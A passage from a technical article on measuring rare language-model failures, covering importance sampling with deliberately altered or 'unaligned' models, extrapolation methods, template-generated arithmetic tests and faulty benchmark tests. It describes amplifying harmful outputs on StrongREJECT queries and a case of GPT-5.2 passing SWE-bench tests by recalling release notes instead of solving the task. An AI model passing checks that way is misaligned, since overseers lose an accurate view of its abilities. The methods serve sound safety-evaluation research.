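where r is the altered model's failure rate. The chi-square divergence, χ², measures how far the proportions of the different failures differ from those in the original model. It is zero in the table, because the alteration makes both kinds of dangerous answer 2,000 times as common.

A second altered model also fails 20% of the time, but almost always by overstating the dose. It denies the interaction only once in 100,000 answers. A dose failure now has a weight of 0.0003, and a denied interaction has a weight of 4. In 99% of tests with 1,000 answers, no denied interaction appears, and the estimate is about 0.00006. The usual 95% interval then runs from about 0.000053 to 0.000067, well below the true rate. In the other 1% of tests, a denied interaction makes the estimate about 40 times too high. Over many tests, the variance of the estimate is 1.6 times that of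 random sampling from the original model, even though the altered model fails 2,000 times as often.

### The cross-entropy method

A developer who can build several altered models has to choose among them without knowing the ideal proposal. The cross-entropy method uses a small pilot sample:

1. The developer draws outputs from a mixture of the candidate models.
2. Someone labels them.
3. Each failure gets a weight w(y), equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the mixture. The weighted failures then stand in for a sample from the ideal proposal.
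4. For each candidate Q, the developer calculates the cross-entropy, −(1/k) · Σ w(y) · h(y) · log Q(y), over the k pilot outputs, and picks the candidate with the lowest value.

A candidate gets a high score, which is bad, if it gives a low probability to any failure that matters in the original model. If the pilot contains both kinds of painkiller failure in their correct proportions, the first altered model scores 2.3 and the second 5.6 after dividing by the total weight, so the method correctly picks the first. But if the pilot happens to contain only dose failures, the scores are 2.1 and 1.6, and the method wrongly picks the second.

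Reichherzer and colleagues saw this happen in a test on six programming cases. With 32 labelled pilot outputs per candidate, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.37, and 95% of estimates were within a factor of 1.84. With 16 outputs, two of the pilots missed an important form of failure, and the factor that covered 95% of estimates rose to 4.52.

A model judge could label the pilot. Its mistakes could lead the developer to choose a poor proposal, which would make the final estimate less precise. But the mistakes would not bias the final estimate as long as people label a fresh sample afterwards.

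### Harmful answers to 313 queries

Angell and colleagues applied the method to 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. One query, for example, asked for help writing a deceptive email. None contained a jailbreak. The researchers first showed how much a single answer can miss by taking one answer to each query, with the model always choosing the most probable next token, and then 10,000 answers at ordinary settings.

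| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with a harmful answer, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A small language model judged the answers, and the right-hand column is very sensitive to its false positives. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, about 63% of queries that never produce a harmful answer would appear to produce one. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge had a lower false-positive rate on their answers, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

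For the importance-sampling estimates, they used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the queries to choose one proposal per target model. The candidates differed in how strongly they altered the model, how much of the original model's probabilities they mixed back in, and how many tokens they generated before the original model took over. The chosen proposal then generated 1,000 answers per query, and the resulting estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the original model. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough for rates around 0.0001.

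That gain is much smaller than in the painkiller example, where all failures had equal weights. Real failures come in many wordings, and the alteration makes some far more common than others.

The comparison also provides little evidence about the lowest rates. With 10,000 answers, even a measured rate of 0.001 has a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The researchers also left out queries for which the original model gave no harmful answer. For one query, their method estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at five in a trillion, which is too low for any direct test to check.

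### Following a trend back to the original model

A developer can also alter the model to several different degrees, measure the failure rate at each, and extrapolate to the unaltered model. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, combine the token probabilities of a model and a less safe variant in varying proportions. They find that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as the mixture approaches the original model, as long as the rate is below about 50%. If the rate is 10%, 1% and 0.1% at three evenly spaced settings, the line predicts 0.01% at the next.

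One test of extrapolation used Qwen 3 4B and harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to predict which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it did better than importance sampling. But the score depends only on how a method ranks the requests, so it would have been the same if every estimated rate had been ten times too high. The factor of 30 therefore does not show how accurate the estimated rates were.

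Reichherzer and colleagues call their method ALE, for "amplify, locate, estimate", and they do check the rates. ALE uses two checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different points in its training, the later of which has had extra training to make a failure rarer. It uses the token probabilities of both to define a series of altered models with a setting α. This setting is −1 for the later checkpoint, 0 for the earlier one and higher for models that fail more.

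To decide where to measure, ALE draws 128 outputs at each of a range of settings, without having people label them. A program calculates how far the outputs' probabilities have moved from those under the earlier checkpoint, and uses this to roughly estimate where the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. ALE then picks a setting near the upper end of the straight section, where failures are common but the line has not begun to flatten.

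All the labels go to one batch of 1,024 outputs at that setting, α*. Counting failures gives the rate there, and the same failures also give the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, and the two checkpoints' token probabilities show how quickly each output's probability changes with α. Averaging over the failures therefore gives the slope:

s = average of d log P_α(y)/dα over the failures in the batch.

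The estimate for any other setting β is

failure rate at β = (failure rate at α*) · e^(s(β − α*)).

In one test, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens (short passwords for a program) without leaking information through its running time. A parser counted any plain equality test as a failure. The amplified batch contained 124 failures, while 2,000 outputs from either checkpoint would typically contain none.

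Across 41 such failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count in 37 cases. Each direct count could take hundreds of thousands of outputs. In a related set of 49 comparisons using smaller batches, 39 estimates were within a factor of three with 256 labels, and 35 were with only 64. Direct sampling with 1,024 labels found no failures in 30 of the 49 comparisons.

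An estimate accurate to within a factor of three is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 0.00001 from a limit of 0.0001, if the trend is straight.

### When the altered model fails differently

Twelve of the 41 rates came from longer programs, in which the same security failure can take several forms. Reichherzer and colleagues compared two estimates from the same batch, one extrapolated and one reweighted by importance sampling. The table shows some of the results. A ratio of 1 means the estimate equals the direct count.

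| Failure rate by direct count | Share of those failures whose form also appeared in the altered batch | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00012 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.00010 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.00008 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.0039 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.00009 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |

In the first row, reweighting gives a rate 77 times too low because the altered model never produced the programs that make up the original model's failures. In the second, one rare program with a huge weight makes the estimate 11 times too high. Reweighting works well in the last two rows, where the altered model fails in mostly the same ways as the original.

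Extrapolation did better in the first two rows, but nothing guarantees this when the forms don't overlap. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gave a counterexample. Suppose a model calls its user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The altered model often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". The extrapolated rate is then one insult in a million answers, but the true rate is 11 times as high.

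If every kind of failure follows its own straight line, the total follows a curve that flattens towards the original model, because the kinds that fall most slowly make up most of the failures that remain. A line fitted where failures are common is therefore too steep and gives too low a rate. Averaging over many different inputs has the same effect. Measuring too close to the point where nearly every output fails makes the estimate too high. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved their measurement one unit of α higher, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three, and most of the others were too high.

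Both estimates come from the same labels, so comparing them requires no further labeling. A large gap suggests that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both can miss the same failures, as in the third row, where both are far too low. The share of overlapping forms would show whether this has happened, but calculating it requires a collection of the original model's failures. If the developer has even a few of these, from complaints or earlier tests, it can use the token probabilities to calculate how likely the altered model is to write them. If the altered model is less likely than the original to write one of them, the estimates may be missing failures like it.

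The second and third rows also show how an automatic check can differ from a person's judgment. The task was to convert a file without running any malicious code hidden in it. In both direct counts, every failure was a program that opened the file with a safe function but did not handle one kind of error. These programs failed the security test without doing anything demonstrably unsafe, so a human reviewer might have accepted them.

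### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a separate proposal for each kind of failure. The training rewards a signal that tends to accompany the failure and penalises the proposal for moving too far from the original model. They tested the method mainly on whether a particular token appears in a short continuation, because the original model's probabilities give an accurate reference rate for that event, even when it almost never happens.

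The study's 319 events included some as rare as one in a billion. Some were tokens that appeared at rates between 10^−8 and 10^−7 in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. For these tokens, about 1,100 outputs from the trained proposal were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, while direct sampling would have needed about 92 million outputs. Two simplified versions of the cross-entropy method gave no measurable gain on these events.

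The gains shrank when an event could happen in more ways. Not counting training, the method used up to 2,090 times fewer outputs than direct sampling when three given words had to appear in a fixed order, but at most 196 times fewer when they could appear in any order. Dangerous medical advice can take far more forms, so the gains there may be smaller still.

Training each proposal took 38,400 outputs, which makes the method unattractive at moderate rates. For one word sequence with a rate of about 0.0001, the trained proposal needed 256 outputs and direct sampling needed about 29,000, so direct sampling took fewer outputs in total once training is counted.

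Yang and colleagues warn that failures the proposal misses cannot be detected from the sample. They monitor how evenly the weights are spread over the observed failures, but this measure can look excellent even when a group of unseen failures accounts for most of the true failure rate.

### Replacing the automatic judge with people

Programs or models judged the outputs in the tests of all these methods, but several methods need few enough labels for people to provide them. The table assumes one minute per label.

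| Method | Labels for one estimate | Time | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | About 500 per query, plus a pilot | 8 hours | An altered model and both models' token probabilities |
| Extrapolation, Pernice and Aranguri | Up to about 2,000 | 33 hours | The same, and a straight trend |
| ALE, Reichherzer and colleagues | 1,024 | 17 hours | Two checkpoints, their token probabilities and a straight trend |
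| Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues | 38,400 in training, then 128 or more | 640 hours | A trainable copy of the model and a signal that accompanies the failure |

The method in the first row would take about 2,600 hours if a developer wanted a separate estimate for each of 313 queries. A developer who only needs the average rate can spread fewer labels over all the queries. Pernice and Aranguri likewise suggest applying their extrapolation to a whole evaluation instead of one prompt. For Iterative Unalignment, a model could judge the outputs during training, and people could label only the final sample.

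Labellers would see failures in perhaps 10% or 20% of the altered model's outputs. Because of the prevalence effect, they should miss a smaller share of failures than they would in a sample with one failure in 10,000. But the altered model's failures may be more blatant than the original's, and high sensitivity to blatant failures doesn't carry over to subtle ones.

False alarms remain a serious problem for importance sampling. In the painkiller example, suppose labellers wrongly flag 0.1% of the acceptable answers. They would raise about one false alarm in 1,000 answers from the altered model, but that answer would have a weight of 1.25, which is 2,500 times the weight of a real failure. On average, false alarms therefore inflate the estimate as much as they do with random sampling. They are easier to find, though, because the developer can have people re-check the few reported failures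 with the largest weights.

The same error affects extrapolation much less. Suppose a batch of 1,024 outputs contains 124 failures, and the line falls from that rate to 0.00001 over the 5.5 steps in the secret-token test. One false alarm among the 900 acceptable outputs makes the slope slightly too shallow and raises the final estimate by about 10%. In a random sample from the original model, the same false-alarm rate would make the failure rate look about 100 times too high. Extrapolation may be the least sensitive to false alarms of all the ways to measure a very low rate with human labels, but the developer has to rely on the trend.

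### Failures concentrated in rare inputs

An altered model helps when failures come from chance in the model's answers. Even fails once in 10,000 tries on every input, so an altered model can work as well for it as in the painkiller example. An altered model can't help with Patchy, which always fails on one input in 10,000 and never on the rest. The altered model's failures on the rest all have a weight of zero, because the original model never fails there. The bad inputs are as rare as before, so people still need as many labels as with random sampling.

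For a model like Patchy, the developer has to make the bad inputs more common. Wu and Hilton studied this form of the problem, asking how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token over random inputs. The top choice is fixed for a given input, so all the variation comes from the input. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, explains that the same identity applies with inputs in place of outputs. The weight is the input's probability under the chosen distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. On small models, Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods had lower average errors than extrapolation from the scores the model gives each token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

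People could in principle label the outputs, but calculating the weights requires a formula for the probability of every input. Such formulas exist for artificial distributions and for problems generated from templates, but nobody has one for the messages that real users send. A developer can still treat logged messages as a fixed pool and sample from it with unequal, known probabilities.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across inputs instead. They start from the failure probability q(x) of each input in a small test set and predict how high it will be for the worst inputs in a much larger deployment:

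1. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log q(x)).
2. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of inputs that score higher.
3. They extend the line to inputs too rare to appear in the test set.

Suppose one input in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. On the fitted line, the exponent shrinks by a third each time inputs become ten times rarer, so one input in 10,000 should reach about 0.002, and one in 100,000 about 0.017. Roughly nine tenths of the average failure rate would then come from inputs rarer than one in 1,000, so an estimate from a test with 1,000 inputs would depend almost entirely on the extrapolated part of the line.

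Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment, which depends on the average failure rate. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, which is accurate enough for an early warning but not for checking a limit on the failure rate.

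This method needs a failure probability for each query, which would be very hard to get from human judges. Most of the experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without any sampling. To cover other wordings, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. Having people judge those answers would take at least a million labels, and 100 answers per query are usually too few to distinguish a failure probability of 0.001 from zero. Even if importance sampling needed only 500 labels per query, a test set of 1,000 queries would take half a million.

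The straight-line forecast can also be wrong. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic to predict how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models tested. In one of the worse cases, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest scores among 2,050 others by 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 60 on the scale of log q(x).

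Forecasts come out too low when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that is missing from the test set. If we can learn little from a model's behaviour on common inputs about how it treats the rare kind, no formula can predict the rare failures from the common ones. The proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and 60, and on the toxic prompts the median reduction was about threefold. The remedy doesn't help an evaluator who has to measure a model as it is.

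## Tasks that a program can check

To show that a failure rate is below one in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 outputs without a failure, whether a person or a program judges them. At the 33 cents Redwood paid per snippet, human labels for that many outputs would cost about $99,000. A program that compares the model's answer with the correct one can check them all in seconds.

### Running the model becomes the main expense

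If each output is 1,000 tokens long and the developer pays $1 per million tokens, the 300,000 outputs cost $300. If a software agent produces each output at $2 per task, they cost $600,000. Some automatic checks also take a lot of computing. Testing a piece of code, for instance, may require installing a whole software project and running its tests, which can take minutes.

Methods that only save labels, such as active testing and stratified sampling, are pointless when a program can check the whole pool. Importance sampling can still help, because it reduces the number of times the model has to run.

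A program also applies the same rule to the last output as to the first, so it doesn't overlook more failures when failures are rare. But rerunning the same check repeats any mistake, so majority voting, which removes many human errors, doesn't help here.

### Redwood's change of task

Redwood had deliberately chosen a task that only people could judge. When Filan asked why on the AXRP podcast, Ziegler said that researchers would eventually have to deal with failures that nobody can define in code. Researchers with an automatic check would also be tempted to use it far more often than they could consult a person, and they might then develop methods that need too many judgments to be useful on real failures.

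After the injury project fell short, the team switched to what dmz called "simple automatically-checkable tasks", because an automatic check let it retrain the model after every small batch of attacks instead of waiting for contractors. The team wanted to know which search methods find failures, how often to retrain, and whether training on weak attacks protects a model against stronger ones. It hoped to return to harder tasks later, though dmz expected that many of the answers would not carry over perfectly.

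Simple tasks would also have made it practical to compare ordinary failure rates, since the millions of verdicts would have required only computing time. But the team gave up this line of work after several months with less progress than it wanted, and seems never to have published failure rates from the simple tasks.

### A hundred thousand versions of one problem

Kim and colleagues used automatic checks to measure low failure rates. They took nine problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and turned them into templates with about 100,000 versions each. In one template, the model has to work out how many pineapples a farmer can harvest in a year, given the size of the field, the number of pineapples per hectare and the number of months between harvests. Changing the names, fruits, units and numbers produces 81,000 versions, and a formula gives the right answer to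 each.

Three fairly small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, answered each version between 16 and 40 times. That makes roughly 80 million answers, which would take one person more than 600 years to judge at one minute each. The researchers stored the answers and drew one at random whenever an experiment needed a new answer.

The measured failure rates are for majority votes, not single answers. For each version, a computer drew several stored answers and counted a failure if the correct answer did not win the vote. Taking more votes removes more of the sporadic mistakes. On a template about sugar and water, Qwen failed 0.295% of the time with four votes, 0.074% with eight and 0.020% with sixteen. Most users ask only once, and the failure rate for single answers is probably higher than any of these.

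The remaining mistakes are concentrated on a few numbers. On the juggling template, 82% of gpt-oss's failures contain the fraction 2/7, which is one of 31 possible values for its blank. Versions with 2/7 therefore fail about 140 times as often as the others. On the pineapple template, 81% of Gemini's failures with eight votes have a field size of 35. With sixteen votes, nearly all its failures combine that size with 43 pineapples per hectare, because the model gets 35 × 43 wrong. Only one version in 540 contains both numbers.

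### Where the factor of 156 comes from

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to draw more of the task versions that a model fails. At first, every value of a blank in the task is equally likely. The computer draws a batch of versions, records the failures, and raises the probability of the values that occur in them. After ten rounds, it estimates the failure rate from weighted draws. The original distribution makes up at least a tenth of the final sampling distribution, so no weight can exceed ten.

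The table gives some of the results, with sixteen votes for Qwen and Gemini and twenty-four for gpt-oss. The last column shows how many times as many versions the model would have to answer with random sampling to get an equally narrow interval.

| Model | Template | Failure rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Pineapples | 0.095% | 156 |
| Qwen | Pineapples | 0.31% | 17 |
| Qwen | Remoras | 0.061% | 16 |
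| gpt-oss | Juggling | 0.034% | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss | Remoras | 0.017% | 3.6 |
| Gemini | Popcorn | 2.6% | 1.0 |

The factor of 156 is by far the highest; the median across all 17 combinations of model and template with sixteen votes is 4.6. With four votes, the reduction for Gemini on the pineapple template is a factor of only 1.06, because sporadic mistakes then outnumber those on 35 × 43. Kim and colleagues find that the method helps more when failures are rarer, but how concentrated the failures are seems to matter more than how rare they are, since the lowest failure rate in the table goes with a reduction of only 3.6.

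A developer might not achieve even these reductions. The researchers tried many batch sizes and counted only settings whose 99% intervals contained the true rate at least 98% of the time. They could check this because they knew the true rate almost exactly. A developer measuring an unknown rate could easily pick a setting whose intervals are too narrow.

The measurements can distinguish models that look identical on ordinary tests. On the remora template with sixteen votes, gpt-oss failed 0.0254% of the time, Gemini 0.0328% and Qwen 0.0614%. All three were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss, a difference far larger than the margins of error.

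The lowest failure rate measured in the paper is 17 times higher than the 0.001% implied by "five nines" in its title. Kim and colleagues left nine of the 27 combinations of model and template out of the main results because they found no failures in about 100,000 versions. Those nine are the most likely to have reached five nines. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.00053% for them, but the calculation assumes that a million draws from the store are independent, even though each version appears about ten times.

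The method also has to find some failures before it can learn where they are. At a failure rate of 0.001%, the largest batch, with 100,000 versions, contains one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Ten such batches are a million draws, and simply counting the failures in that many draws would estimate the rate with a standard error of about 30% of its value.

### Mistakes in the answer key

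A program that compares answers is only as accurate as its answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes in fifteen popular benchmarks covering subjects such as arithmetic, logic and reading comprehension. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected any errors they found in the key and removed faulty questions.

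Reviewers checked a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, removed 26 and corrected the answer to one. (Their paper's introduction gives the error rate as 5%.) One of the faulty questions describes ten stalls of cows and then distributes more cows among "the twenty stalls". The one wrong answer alone would give a perfect model an apparent failure rate of 0.33%, 33 times a limit of 0.01%.

On most of the benchmarks, such errors caused more than half of the models' apparent failures, but some failures were real. In one question, a man stirs his coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models available in January 2025 answered that "it" was the pen. Developers who dismiss the last few percent of errors on an old benchmark as noise will overlook mistakes like this.

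The search could only find questions on which some model disagreed with the answer key. If every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, nobody inspects the question, and the models get credit for it. The cleaned benchmarks also contain only 3,000 questions in total, so by the rule of three, a model that answered all of them correctly could still have a failure rate of 0.1%.

A template can generate any number of questions, but a mistake in its formula or wording can affect thousands of versions. The sugar-and-water template adds teaspoons of sugar and cups of water into a single total. In one version, the ratio is 15 to 1, the total is 736, and the expected answer is 690 teaspoons of sugar. Qwen often tried to convert the cups into teaspoons first, and 86% of its failures on this template came from versions with one cup of water in the ratio. The conversion was wrong, but a teacher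 might also blame the question for adding two different units.

The cross-entropy method moves towards whatever the program counts as a failure, including mistakes in the answer key. This makes such mistakes easier to find, because a person who reads a few dozen of the reported failures will probably notice that they have the same fault.

### Tests that reject right programs and accept wrong ones

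Code is harder to check than arithmetic, because many different programs can solve the same problem. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. In each task, the model must fix a reported problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks before OpenAI chose the 500.

Many faulty tests survived that review. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests for one task import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. The description of another task covers one fault in a mathematical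 function, but the tests also check for two other faults.

The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. But those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the hidden tests could fail about that share of it.

Models sometimes pass such tests anyway, because their training data included the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible from the description alone. In its written reasoning for one task, the model recalled the release notes of the software it was fixing, which mention the exact parameter that the tests require. The failure rate measured on public problems may therefore be much lower than the rate on new ones.

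Tests can also accept programs that don't work. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. They added tests for code that the original tests never ran, and tests that catch plausible but wrong fixes written by a program. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the top 30 agents' previously passing fixes. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. All 30 agents changed rank (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026).

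Stronger tests introduce errors of their own. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks whose new tests depended on details of the official solution, and had to revise or remove those tests before the main evaluation. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot software, rejects audits that look for only one kind of error.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. People and AI agents reviewed the tasks separately. They disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which people named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks and the agents in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired many tasks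 and discarded others, leaving 642.

These error rates matter even when models fail a third of the time, and they make a failure rate of 0.01% impossible to measure. If one task in 1,000 has a test that rejects correct fixes, a perfect model will appear to fail 0.1% of the time, ten times that rate. People can remove most of these false alarms by reading the reported failures, as they can with human labels.

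Wrong programs that pass are harder to deal with, because nobody has a reason to read them. As with human labellers, a developer can mix known failures into the outputs and count how many the check catches. The wrong fixes that Yu and colleagues generated could serve as the known failures.

### What the program leaves out

A check can work exactly as its programmer intended and still cover only part of what people care about. The arithmetic program compares only the final number, so a model can pass with faulty reasoning if its answer is right. Software tests may pass a program that is insecure or impossible to maintain. *RoboBugBench* reports that in earlier research on automatic program repair, programs often passed their tests because the repair had deleted a feature.

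The injuries in Redwood's task would have been particularly difficult for a program to detect. A list of words such as "blood" and "wound" would miss the man who is shot with "the effect that you'd expect", and would wrongly flag a character who recalls an old wound. The developer would know precisely how often outputs contained the listed words, but would still need people to determine how that rate relates to the rate of injuries.

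*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tasks by whether a perfect model is possible. On a fully verifiable task, the input determines the right output, so a model could in principle be perfect. On some other tasks, the right output also depends on context missing from the input, such as a patient's kidney function, and a model could become perfect if the user supplied it. On unverifiable tasks, people would disagree about the right output even with all the context, so no model can satisfy everyone.

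A developer can therefore sensibly aim for five nines (a failure rate of 0.001%) in arithmetic. But when competent people disagree about 300 outputs in a million, as in the earlier example, the measured rate can be that low only if a rule settles most of the disputes in the model's favour.

### From arithmetic to medical advice

A low failure rate on a checkable task does not show that the same model rarely gives dangerous medical advice. The ranking of two models can reverse even between two arithmetic templates. With sixteen votes, Qwen fails more than twice as often as gpt-oss on the remora template. On a template about placing eggs on trays, gpt-oss fails 0.16% of the time, and Kim and colleagues found no failures by Qwen. The ranking could easily change between arithmetic and medicine too.

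Majority voting is also harder with free-form text. A computer can count how many of sixteen answers equal 12, but sixteen paragraphs of medical advice will all be worded differently, so someone would first have to decide which ones mean the same thing. Without voting, failures are more sporadic, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well when failures are sporadic.

A developer could try to convert one rate into the other by measuring both on several models and looking for a stable ratio. But at a rate of 0.0001, that would take about a million human labels per model, and the ratio might still not hold for the next model.

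### Rehearsing with a known failure rate

Checkable tasks are more useful for testing the methods. Someone who estimates a rate from 10,000 human labels can't tell how far off the estimate is, because the true rate is unknown. On a checkable task, a program can judge ten million outputs, which is enough to measure a rate of 0.0001 to within about 6%. The developer can then hide most of the verdicts, apply a sampling method as if each verdict came from a person, and compare the estimate with the rate from the full set.

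Kim and colleagues tested their intervals in this way. They calculated the true rate from a billion draws from their stored answers, and repeated each estimate 100 times. That is rather few, because a method whose 99% intervals contained the true rate only 95% of the time would still capture it in at least 98 of 100 repetitions in about one test in eight. A developer can run thousands of repetitions, since they take almost no compute once the answers are stored.

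A rehearsal can reveal problems that a single estimate would not show. Suppose a developer rehearses the stratified sample from the running example, with 2,300 flagged and 7,700 unflagged outputs, on a very large pool with the same proportions. The usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 88% of the time if the judge misses ten failures per million outputs, and about 54% of the time if it misses 100 per million.

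The rehearsal has to include the difficulties of the real measurement. To avoid the temptation that Ziegler described, the developer should allow no more verdicts than people could provide. The learning phase of Kim and colleagues' method uses 5,000 to a million verdicts, so some of their settings would be far too expensive with human verdicts. The developer should also add errors to the verdicts, for example by reversing 0.1% of those on acceptable outputs, because a method that works with perfect verdicts may fail at that error rate.

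The number of runs the cross-entropy method saves also depends on how failures are spread across inputs. It can save many runs on a model like Patchy, whose failures all come from a few inputs, but none on a model like Even, which is equally likely to fail on every input. A developer who doesn't know which pattern to expect should rehearse on both.
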